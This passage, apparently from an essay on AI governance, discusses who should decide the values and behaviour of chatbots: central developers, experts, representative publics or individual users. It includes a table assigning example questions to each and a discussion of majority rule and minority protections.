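A weaker claim is still plausible, namely that covering more groups, covering more contexts and defending against more attacks compete for the same fixed budget. Sahoo and colleagues suggest focusing on a core set of values, defending only against plausible attacks, or spending much more where the stakes are high. They also propose combining regional modules with a universal safety module. They warn that developers could use the trilemma to excuse biased systems, and say that current systems could improve a lot before reaching any theoretical limit.

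### The case for one controlling body

A central body can pay for a random sample, verify the participants, enforce minimum protections and take responsibility for the result, all of which scattered contributors can't easily do. Coyne adds that developers have a reputation to protect, and perhaps an interest in free speech, when their models talk to users.

However, knowing what people want does not give a company the right to decide for them. Coyne warns that leaving every judgment to a few designers risks elitism and paternalism. In his account, raters can have authority only if they are a random or representative group and the developer agrees to be bound by their decisions. Without that agreement, a large consultation may be what Peter and Devlin, following earlier critics, call "participation-washing", which appears inclusive but gives communities no real influence.

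Central control also makes mistakes harder to notice. If one provider has a 10% chance of overlooking a group's needs, there is a 10% chance that every available model does so. With ten such providers working independently, the chance that all of them overlook those needs is one in ten billion, and users can spot one model's mistake by comparing it with the others. But real providers are far from independent, as the similar values of the 21 models in Zhang and colleagues' study suggest, and adding providers does little to reduce blind spots while they share data and methods.

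The remaining objection is that everyone depends on the owner's later choices. The owner can set aside the public's proposals, as Anthropic largely did after its experiment with a public constitution. Scale AI's customers could leave after Meta's purchase, but people who are badly served by a dominant chatbot may have no comparable alternative.

### Who should decide which questions

Central control is easier to defend for some questions than for others. Coyne recommends that developers collect feedback separately for each quality they want in a model and give raters the role that suits that quality. The first four questions in the table adapt his examples, and the last adds a case for individual choice.

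| Question | Who could decide | Reason | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this dose of medicine correct? | Experts | There is a fact to get right | Whom to trust when experts disagree |
| Is it offensive to repeat a word from a popular song? | A sample of the community | The answer depends on the community's standards | Which community counts |
| Should a chatbot say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer? | A representative public group | Refusing affects democratic debate | Whether a majority may withhold a fact |
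| Should a chatbot sound excited or neutral? | The developer or the user | There is no correct answer | Whose preference matters more |
| Should its condolences mention faith? | The user | The choice mainly affects the user | What to do if the user states no preference |

The election question is the most contentious. Coyne assigns it to the public, even though there is a fact about who won, because refusing to answer raises questions of democratic legitimacy. A developer could use evidence to determine who won and ask the public only whether chatbots should answer such questions. Even then, a majority that preferred chatbots not to answer would deprive other people of a true answer.

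Coyne would let developers decide on tone because they own the product. Letting users choose seems better for pluralism, since one person's choice of tone hardly affects anyone else. The argument for individual choice is weaker when a user wants help harming others or confirmation of a dangerous false belief.

Public decisions need limits as well. Coyne notes that majority rule is easier to accept when people who lose one vote have a chance of winning others. A group that is 5% of the population and disagrees with the majority on most questions will lose nearly every vote. Such a group may need guaranteed protections, or a version of the model that it can adapt.

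Separate processes can still give conflicting answers. Experts may confirm that a dose is correct, the public may want chatbots not to discuss doses, and a user may urgently need the information. Coyne acknowledges that someone must decide how much each judgment counts, and that this again raises the question of who should decide. At present, developers usually decide this when they choose how to combine the scores.
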